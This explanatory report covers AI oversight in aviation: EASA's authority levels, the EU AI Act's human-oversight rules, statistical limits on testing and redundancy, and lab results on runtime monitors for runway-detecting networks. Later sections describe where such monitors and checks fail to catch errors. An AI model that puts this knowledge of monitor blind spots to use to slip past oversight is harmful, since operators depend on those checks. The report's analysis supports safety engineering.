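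At Level 2B, the user and the AI divide the work and can redistribute it during the flight. In EASA's example of a descent, the AI controls the speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude and trim. EASA allocates each task to one of them at a time, and the pilot does not interfere with the throttles. The pilot must still be able to intervene if the AI mismanages the speed, and so has to monitor it. A virtual co-pilot could also replace one of the two people now in the cockpit, as in the proposals for smaller crews that researchers have tested in simulators.

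Oversight at Level 3A depends on the system alerting the operator. A drone operator in charge of 20 flights is unlikely to notice one drifting off course unless the system flags it, so if the alert fails, the operator may never intervene. At Level 3B, no person is there to intervene, so any protection has to come from equipment or from limits on where and how the system operates.

Applicants must classify a system by the highest level it can reach and choose the higher level if in doubt. The level stays the same throughout a flight, even if the pilot switches part of the system off. It describes the pilot's authority over the system but not how much time the pilot has to use it. For example, a pilot has full authority over a Level 2A automatic landing at 50 feet, but only a few seconds to intervene.

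EASA's latest guidance extends the scale at both ends. Its September 2026 conference paper includes a Level 0 for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog post about Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only after an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system imitates a watchful human. If the post is accurate, EASA is considering a form of oversight in which no person watches the flight.

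### What the EU AI Act requires

Delegated oversight could be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns oversight by "natural persons". It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

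- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Stopping an AI system in flight takes some design work. A factory robot may be safe when it stops, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so the system has to hand control to a pilot or to a simpler automatic function. The pilot also needs enough time and information to take over.

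In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, describes two further features: built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and guidance to help people decide whether, when and how to intervene. The law calls for these features only "where appropriate" because, according to the commentary, legislators did not want to impose them on every high-risk system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require this human redundancy in aircraft.

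Most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to aircraft and other products covered by aviation's framework law. Article 108 amends that law, so the European Commission must now take into account the section containing Article 14 when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI safety components. As adopted in 2024, Article 108 covers rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. Article 14's requirements will therefore bind an aircraft manufacturer only in the form that aviation rules adopt. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to support AI in these areas and to create a framework that could later extend to others.

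In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows how part of this translation might work. He links Article 14 to objectives in EASA's ethics guidance, but moves over-reliance on AI into the guidance on human factors. That groups it with alerts, displays and workload, which engineers can test with pilots in a simulator.

The Act and EASA's levels treat human involvement differently. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can still be high-risk even if a human is involved. In EASA's scheme, the AI level depends on the user's authority and helps determine which objectives apply. A manufacturer could therefore face fewer requirements by adding a human decision, so EASA has good reason to check that the person can really make that decision.

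### Who should have the final say

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, want AI to have less authority than EASA's levels allow. Their joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, argues that an AI system should only present options, never a fixed outcome, and should show how it selected them and how confident it is in them. They say pilots should choose which option to use, if any, start any action themselves, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. ECA told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority", and it cautioned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority.

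This position is compatible with Levels 1A and 1B but not with 2B or 3. Within Level 2A, an assistant that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided to land could be acceptable, but a system that made that decision itself would not be, even if the pilot could override it.

The associations point out that an AI system may stop responding at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), or invent a solution without indicating that it has done so. An experienced pilot may find a way out of a situation that the training data did not cover. The associations also warn that pilots who rely too heavily on AI may neglect their own senses, which would weaken the check that pilots are supposed to provide.

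According to EASA, giving a human the right to decide does not ensure a useful check. A pilot who always accepts the AI's first option is still the sole decision-maker, but catches none of its mistakes. EASA therefore does not consider a human "in the loop" enough, and its conference paper suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

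The need to act quickly can also favour automatic action. In the hypothetical landing approach with a clear alert, the human steps take eight seconds. An automatic go-around that the pilot could override would save most of that time. The pilots' associations could accept this more easily if conventional software triggered the manoeuvre, since the AI would then have no authority over it.

ECA and IFALPA's strongest reply to EASA is that people who answer for an outcome need a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. EASA holds the user accountable throughout Level 2, including Level 2B, where it describes the user's authority as only partial. A pilot could therefore have to answer for a decision that a virtual co-pilot made with some independence. EASA's safeguard is that the pilot can intervene in every action, but this helps only if the pilot notices the problem in time.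 The associations add that unclear liability could lead pilots to choose the option that best protects them from blame rather than the one with the best outcome.

EASA considers existing accountability arrangements unaffected at Levels 1 and 2. It accepts that Level 3 will need separate consideration because authority passes to the AI. The associations object that some authority has already passed to the AI at Level 2B.

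## What probability theory says about testing and redundancy

The safety of a supervised AI system depends on how often it makes a dangerous error and how often the people or equipment watching it miss that error. A manufacturer can try to measure the error rate by testing the system or observing a fleet, and can add a second checker so that fewer errors get through. Probability theory shows the limits of both methods.

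### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If engineers see no failures in n hours, they can rule out any rate so high that a clean record would have been very unlikely. For 95% confidence, they find the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

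If a system runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of hours it ran. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the upper bound is one failure per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 hours of testing is too little to establish that.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million hours annually. The table shows how long this fleet would have to fly failure-free to support each certification limit.

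| Class of failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About five weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

These times assume no failures. A single failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the ten years become almost sixteen. A system that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of completing the period without a failure. For a 90% chance, a system's failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

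The billion-hour limit is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems. But 30 years without a failure would give the fleet in the table an upper bound on the failure rate of only one in 30 million hours.

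### When the count has to restart

The rule of three assumes that somebody notices every failure. If operators notice only half of them, the true upper bound is twice as high as the calculated one. This is a serious problem for a network that marks runways, because errors that nobody labels don't appear in the record.

The fleet must also build up its hours in conditions similar to those it will fly in later. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that engineers have no method for converting it into a figure for a different environment. Ten years of flights to large airports in dry climates would provide little evidence of how a network handles a small airfield under snow.

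Finally, the system must stay the same. A repair to conventional software can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network makes this problem worse, since it may change every weight.

If the manufacturer retrained the network every year, no version would fly more than 3 million hours. The lowest upper bound that a version's flight record could support would be one failure per million hours, which is enough for major failures but not for hazardous ones. Frequent updates can therefore improve a network but leave fewer flight hours on each version to show how reliable it is.

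### The two papers of 1993

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure per 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

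The paper examines two possible shortcuts. One is to run the tests faster than real time, which works only for systems that rarely receive an input. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 1.3 years. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing it would take more than a million years.

The other shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing bugs had cut one program's probability of failing on an input from 98% to less than 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

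Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because faults that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if a manufacturer built such a reliable program, nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time.

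They also criticised the aviation software standard of the time, which they read as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove one, accepting evidence of good development practice instead. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that some engineers had since cited their argument to defend this approach, while others wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini still favoured probabilities, because the choice between two development methods depends on which is more likely to produce a safe system.

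The retrospective also explains that the limit on what engineers can prove depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. Contrary to a common belief, the 1993 paper did not set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible. But as simulated tests get longer, their results depend more on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks them is correct.

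### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three assumes no prior knowledge of a new system. Engineers usually know something, such as how an earlier version performed, and they can use Bayesian statistics to combine this prior evidence with operating experience. In the simplest version of the method that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the prior evidence counts as b extra failure-free hours, and the upper bound becomes 3/(b + n).

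Suppose an earlier version of a network flew 30 million hours without a failure, and the new version has flown 3 million. The new version's own record supports an upper bound of one failure in a million hours. If engineers credit it with a tenth of the earlier hours, the bound improves to one in 2 million. If they credit it with all of them, the bound improves to one in 11 million, which satisfies the limit for hazardous failures. The bound therefore depends mostly on how similar the engineers judge the two versions to be. The formula makes that judgement explicit, but the new version would have to fly for years before engineers could confirm the judgement from its own record.

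Littlewood and Strigini make much the same objection. To claim that a system will probably run for a million hours after testing it for only a thousand, an engineer must have believed the claim before the test. A company's past success doesn't justify such a strong belief either. Few companies could show that ten out of ten earlier products met their targets, and even if one could, and nothing else were known, the expected chance that its next product would do so is only 11/12.

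The case for prior evidence is strongest for programs that may contain no relevant faults. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good development practice is better evidence that a program is faultless than that it has any particular failure rate. If engineers can justify 90% confidence that a program is faultless, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 10%, about the same as for the fleet that flies for 30 years at the billion-hour limit. This argument could work for a short program that engineers can verify completely, but it is of little use for a neural network that already makes errors in tests.

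### Multiplying small probabilities

Designers can instead require less reliability from each component and install several. Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, safety software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

Redundancy can greatly reduce the chance of failure if the components fail independently, because their failure probabilities multiply. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that each fail once in a million runs, with a voter that gives a wrong result only if at least two fail together. This would happen in about 3 in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours.

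Without independence, the same three programs could have a failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1% per hour. Independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware faults if the components have separate housings and power supplies, but that separation doesn't prevent two programmers from making the same mistake. Even hardware can have a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment is described below, mention an aircraft that crashed after a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

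Testing can't establish independence at the level aviation needs. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so that two independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and most likely never see it happen. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and underestimate how often both fail together by a factor of 1,000.

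### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using programs that fail often enough to measure. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other.

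Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 cases with two or more programs failing.

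About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding then caused wrong answers in borderline cases. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed by publication all affected programs from both universities, so the distance between the teams had not prevented them.

The experiment involved a single task and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and said it did not mean that multiple versions were useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of inaccuracy.

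A replication, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports both the main finding and the caveat. It gave the original specification to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. With independent failures, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure.

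### Why neural networks may share errors

Even people or programs that never influence each other can fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one image in ten is hazy. Two networks always find the runway in clear images, but each misses it in 20% of hazy ones, and so in 2% of all images. If their misses on hazy images are independent, both miss the runway in 4% of hazy images, or 0.4% of all images. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give 0.04%, which is ten times too low.

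Similar training data can make this worse. If neither developer has images of low sun on wet runways, both networks may fail in those conditions, even if their designs differ. Both may also learn the same mistake from the same mislabelled images or the same simulator.

Most of the recent measurements come from language models, which differ greatly from a landing network. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the failures of two software agents that used the same language model, where 1 means they always failed together. Giving one agent a different model reduced the correlation significantly in all six comparisons. Choosing a model from another company did not consistently reduce it further, but the experiment included only one such model.

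*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers a likely explanation: companies train their models on overlapping public data and sometimes adapt them from the same base model. It recommends measuring the correlation again after every update. On an aircraft, retraining one of two redundant networks could therefore invalidate the evidence for the pair as well as for the retrained network.

These findings support EASA's refusal to lower the assurance level of redundant machine-learning components. A manufacturer that wanted credit for a second network would have to show that the two networks' errors are uncorrelated, or measure how much they overlap.

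### From image errors to system failures

Independence also matters within a single network that examines many images in a row. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works out how accurate such a network must be to meet a system's safety target. Its example is a network that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if it finds one. The safety assessment allows the network to miss one sign in 5,000.

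The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The system therefore misses a sign only if the network fails on 7 or more images. If the misses are independent, the binomial distribution shows that the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the target. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. At that rate, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000.

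This makes testing far more practical. A developer can measure a miss rate of about 10% with thousands of images. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would be enough for the chosen precision. By the rule of three, a direct test of the system would need 15,000 signs without a miss, and a stricter target would soon make such a test impossible.

The saving depends on misses being independent from one image to the next, an assumption Pai states. Twelve images taken within a few seconds show the same sign in the same light. If glare hid the sign in all of them or in none, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Before relying on the calculation, a developer would need to check how often misses occur in consecutive images.

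### Two checkers

The same reasoning applies when two people supervise an AI system. Suppose each of them misses a proportion p of its errors, and their misses have a correlation of r. The probability that both miss an error is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. If r is 0, the checkers are independent. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same errors, so the second checker catches nothing the first one missed.

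| Each checker misses | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.2 | Both miss, r = 0.5 | Both miss, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 13.2% | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.43% | 1.02% | 1.61% |

If each person misses 30% of errors, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses more than doubles the share of errors that get past both, from 9% to 19.5%. The relative increase is larger for better checkers. If each misses only 2%, the same correlation makes the pair miss about 25 times as many errors as they would if their misses were independent. At this correlation, the second checker misses at least half of the errors the first one misses, however good both are.

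A manufacturer that relies on a crew to turn a hazardous error into a major one may need them to catch 99% of such errors. Two pilots who each miss 10% would just meet that target if their misses were independent. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses would let 1.9% of the errors through, almost twice the 1% allowed.

The correlation can also be negative if the checkers have complementary strengths, such as when one pilot watches the instruments while the other looks outside. With p at 30% and r at −0.2, both would miss only 4.8% of the errors. But p has to describe how people behave when they work together. If each pilot checks less carefully because the other is there, p rises, and the pair may lose much of its advantage even if r is zero.

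Researchers have to measure p and r because theory can't provide their values. They can do this, for example, by counting how many staged failures single people and pairs miss in a laboratory, or how many bad outputs a runtime monitor lets through. Measurement is easiest when the checkers are poor. If each misses 30% of failures, fewer than a hundred staged failures would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from independence. If each missed one in 1,000, a correlation of just 0.01 would make double misses eleven times as common as independence predicts, but researchers would need to stage nearly 300,000 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing a single double miss.

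The correlations also depend on the kind of error. Two pilots may be almost independent when one mishears an altitude, but a shared display that shows the wrong altitude is likely to mislead both. A correlation measured for one kind of error may therefore be badly wrong for another.

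## Laboratory tests of software monitors for neural networks

A runtime monitor misses some of the network's errors and raises false alarms. It has to evaluate each output without access to the correct answer, so it checks for signs that tend to accompany errors, such as an unusual input or an impossible result. Researchers have measured how well several of these signs indicate errors in the networks used for vision-based landing.

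### Checks on the image

The simplest monitor tests whether the aircraft is within the network's ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked whether the aircraft was inside a cone of positions reaching three nautical miles from the runway, on a path sloping down at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with limited roll, pitch and yaw. Such rules are easy to write and verify, but they need information from outside the image. The researchers had no weather data, so their monitor couldn't check for fog, which their ODD excluded. In flight, the aircraft's position would probably come from satellite navigation, which jamming may block just when the crew most needs the camera.

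An out-of-distribution monitor compares the image with the training data instead. Dario and colleagues built one that measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). It rejects an image if any of the four values is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. This should catch an image full of electrical noise, but it could easily miss unusual runway markings, which barely change the overall brightness. More complex detectors analyse the content of the image. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not predict errors perfectly, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or get a familiar one wrong.

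### Uncertainty and disagreement

Developers can also train a network to output an uncertainty estimate with each answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained this way on about 10,000 images from LARD, a public collection of runway images. For each corner of the runway, the network gives the coordinates and a standard deviation, which indicates how large an error to expect. On 1,261 validation images, the typical standard deviation was about one pixel. The estimates matched the actual errors well, but the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

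These estimates are reliable only for images similar to the training data. An unfamiliar image may cause the network both to put a corner in the wrong place and to give a small standard deviation, so the error comes without a warning.

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. If three networks place a corner within a pixel of each other, the answer is probably sound. If each pair disagrees by 20 pixels, at least two of the networks are wrong. But the comparison can't reveal an error that all three share. The aircraft's computer also has to run every network on every image.

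### Consistency with the shape of the runway

Satellite navigation receivers compare redundant signals to detect a faulty satellite. In their 2025 paper, Valentin and colleagues adapted this method to runway corners. Four corners provide eight numbers, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each, while the aircraft's position and orientation involve only six unknowns. The computer finds the position and orientation that best fit all eight numbers, then calculates where the corners should appear. It divides each gap between the calculated and marked coordinates by the network's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the network's errors follow the predicted distributions, the total has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because two of the eight numbers are redundant. The probability of exceeding a threshold t is then

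P(total > t) = e^(−t/2)

A threshold of 9.2 would therefore reject 1% of normal images.

To test the check, the researchers simulated a common error in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far corners, and the totals for these cases were clearly separate from those for normal images.

However, the check can miss errors that shift all four corners just as a different aircraft position would, because the corners remain consistent and the total stays small. According to the paper, detection becomes harder as the errors become more correlated, and impossible if the correlation is perfect. At an airport with two parallel runways of the same size, a network that marked the wrong one could pass the check.

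A position that passes the check may therefore still be wrong. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate a protection level, an upper limit on the error that holds with a chosen probability even if the check has missed a fault. For each corner, they find the false reading that would shift the calculated position most while leaving the smallest gaps. They then work out how large this fault could become before the check would almost certainly catch it, and add an allowance for ordinary noise. If the protection level exceeds the error allowed for the landing, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft has to rely on other instruments.

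With four corners, this method can cover a fault in only one. The three correct corners provide six numbers, exactly enough to determine position and orientation, while two would provide only four. The misplaced far end in the 2025 test involved two corners, so the protection level wouldn't cover it, although the consistency check detected it. Marking more points on the runway would help. If another sensor supplied the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns would remain, and the method could cover faults in two corners.

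The calculation also requires a fault rate. Operators of satellite navigation can estimate one from historical records, but no such records exist for networks that mark runways. Bruvik and colleagues assume that every corner is equally likely to be faulty and that the faults are independent. Glare at the far end of a runway would probably affect both far corners, so double faults could be much more common than independence would imply.

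Monitors can also check a network's result against the laws of motion or another sensor's reading. An airliner on approach covers about 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so if two images taken at that interval give positions 200 metres apart, at least one of the positions is wrong. A radio altimeter can check the calculated height without using the camera.

### Inside the network

The methods described so far mostly treat the network as a closed box. Valentin and colleagues (2026) examined a landing network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the image and giving an answer. They used an algorithm to break these activations into combinations of 512 recurring patterns.

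The training images came from four sources with different colours and textures. The researchers assumed that a pattern about equally common in all four represented something real about runways, such as an edge or a painted marking, and that a pattern concentrated in one or two represented the style of the images. They counted the more evenly spread half of the patterns as real features, and found that these accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance on all patterns. A second network, which had not first been trained on other images, scored about 80% despite a much larger average error (7.4 pixels instead of 4.4), so the score did little to distinguish the better network from the worse one. The researchers also note that a flaw common to all four sources, such as constantly clear skies, would look like a real feature.

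They then built a monitor that accepts an image only if enough of the relevant patterns are present. One version used just 34 of the 512 patterns and achieved an AUROC of 0.96. This means that, given a random good image and a random bad one, the monitor would score the good one higher 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The bad images were crops that left out all four corners of the runway. The test therefore showed that the monitor was good at detecting missing corners. It didn't measure whether the monitor could detect that the network was about to misplace a visible corner by five pixels, which is harder and matters more during a landing.

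### Three monitors on the same images

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors. They trained a small network to draw a box around the runway in an image, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted a box as correct only if it closely matched the true one. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

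The tests covered the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors described above, along with a third that inspects values near the network's output. During training, this third monitor records the ranges of values that accompany correct answers. It later rejects an answer if the values fall outside those ranges.

| Monitor | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Correct answers rejected, as a share of all images | Errors among rejected images |
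|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how selective each monitor was. Because the network was wrong on about 20% of all images, a monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20%. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors scored barely higher. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors but rejected 41% of the images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

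This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the network within its approved conditions even if the network would make no mistakes outside them. The ranking also depends on the test. When the researchers added strong electrical noise to the images, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every noisy image, but the monitor of internal values, which was the most selective in the first test, caught only about one error in 17.

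### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the problem it detects is rare. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of normal ones. In a million images, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar images and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones, so about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could flag only about one normal image in 10,500.

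A camera that takes ten images a second would take 1,200 during a two-minute approach, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 12 of them. The system can discard a flagged image, but it can't alert the crew or switch to a backup controller every time.

Designers can reduce false alerts by combining successive images. Suppose the system issues an alert only if the monitor flags at least three images out of five. If false flags are independent and each image has a 1% chance of one, the chance of a false alert for each group of five is about 0.001%. If an unfamiliar condition lasts for all five images and the monitor has an independent 95% chance of catching it in each, the chance of an alert rises to 99.9%. If one group in 10,000 shows an unfamiliar condition, only about 9% of alerts would be false.

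But successive images are very similar. If an odd-shaped cloud triggers a false flag in one image, it will probably do the same in the next four. If a tenth of false flags have a lasting cause like this, about 0.1% of normal groups would trigger an alert, and about 91% of alerts would again be false. Combining images removes brief, random mistakes but not persistent ones. It also doesn't help if the monitor can't recognise an unfamiliar condition in any of the images.

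### Detecting drift across a fleet

Changes too small to see in a single image may become clear in data from a whole fleet. To detect such drift, engineers choose a reference sample, such as images from the flights that supported approval. They reduce each image to one or more numbers, such as its brightness or the network's uncertainty estimate, and compare recent values with those from the reference sample.

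They also need a statistic that measures the difference, commonly the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 30% of the reference images are darker than a certain level but 42% of recent images are, the gap at that level is 12 percentage points. With 1,000 independent images in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 7 points only 1% of the time. With 100,000 in each, that threshold falls to about 0.7 points, so a test on data from a large fleet may detect changes that have no practical importance. The images also have to be independent, and a thousand images from one approach provide far less information than one image from each of a thousand approaches.

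The monitor's alarms also depend on which images engineers choose as the reference. If the reference contains only summer flights, the monitor will raise an alarm every winter. If engineers replace it each month with the previous month's images, they may never notice a lens that yellows over several years, because the images change so little from one month to the next.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. In the following example, the engineers track the fleet's average brightness, which normally varies at random from day to day. A small drift shifts the average by one standard deviation of the daily values, and a large drift by four. Each check's threshold is measured in standard deviations of the average that check uses, and only changes in one direction count.

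| Check | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, small drift | Average delay, large drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily average | 2 | 6 weeks | 6 days | 1 day |
| Daily average | 3 | 2 years | 6 weeks | 1 day |
| Weekly average | 3 | 14 years | 19 days | 1 week |

Raising the daily threshold from 2 to 3 nearly eliminates false alarms, but detecting a small drift then takes weeks instead of days. The weekly average detects a small drift sooner than the daily one with the same threshold, because random variation partly cancels out over seven days. It takes longer to detect a sudden large change, so an operator might run both checks. Regulators' proposals leave the choice of thresholds to the applicant.

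### When drift and performance diverge

Engineers often monitor drift because they can't measure performance directly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers track changes in a model's inputs or outputs instead.

The degraded images in the experiment by Dario and colleagues show how misleading this substitute can be. A fleet could use the share of images that an out-of-distribution monitor flags as its measure of drift. In their experiment, that share and the network's error rate changed very differently:

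| Test images | Flagged by the out-of-distribution monitor | Network errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 20% |
| Heavy fog added | 95% | 29% |
| Medium "frosted" blur added | 19% | 39% |

In heavy fog, the monitor flagged nearly every image, although the network still handled about 70% of them correctly. The frosted blur nearly doubled the network's errors but left the share of flagged images almost unchanged, because the monitor's four measurements were poorly suited to detecting it. Engineers who watched only the flags would have reacted strongly to the fog and missed the blur, which was more harmful.

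A better input monitor might have detected the blur, but no input monitor can detect that the correct answers have changed if the inputs stay the same, such as when airlines adopt a slower climb but file the same flight plans.

### Estimating performance with few correct answers

If correct answers arrive late, a company can still measure performance, but only for an earlier period. For example, if labelling takes two months, the error rate calculated today is for predictions made at least two months ago.

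*CUBICS* is a method that estimates performance separately in each set of conditions and makes better use of the labels that do arrive. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested it on road images with a network that detects people, cars and other objects. The network found 65% of 24,650 people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure hid this weakness almost completely, since missing all 22 would have lowered it by only 0.02 percentage points.

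The method starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each set of conditions, so its estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 25%. With so few observations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Engineers can therefore see that the network may be weak in these conditions and that they need more data. If the system can't identify the conditions with certainty, it can split an observation between the possible ones, for example by counting a miss as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

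These separate estimates are also useful when no new images have been labelled. Suppose earlier flights showed that a landing network missed 1% of runways in most conditions but 10% of wet runways in low sun. If approaches to wet runways in low sun rise from 2% to 20% of the total, the expected overall miss rate rises from about 1.2% to 2.8%. A company could calculate this from weather records and the earlier miss rates. But the calculation assumes that the miss rate within each set of conditions has stayed the same, which would be wrong if the cameras had deteriorated.

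Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the same assumption. It also gives old and new observations equal weight, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If a network gets 99% of 10,000 cases right and then only 90% of the next 100, its overall success rate falls only to 98.9%. The number of categories can also become a problem, since ten weather and lighting variables with three possible values each would create 59,049 combinations, most of which a fleet would rarely or never encounter. And if the system mistakes clear days for foggy ones, the good results from those days can make the estimate for fog too optimistic.

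### Failures chosen by the testers

The researchers created most of the failures in the landing studies. They moved the far end of the runway, cropped its corners out of the picture or added blur with a filter. The tests therefore covered only problems that somebody had anticipated, which may leave out the most dangerous unfamiliar inputs. Results for one artificial problem also don't reliably predict results for another. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with a medium defocus blur but only 19% of those with a medium frosted blur.

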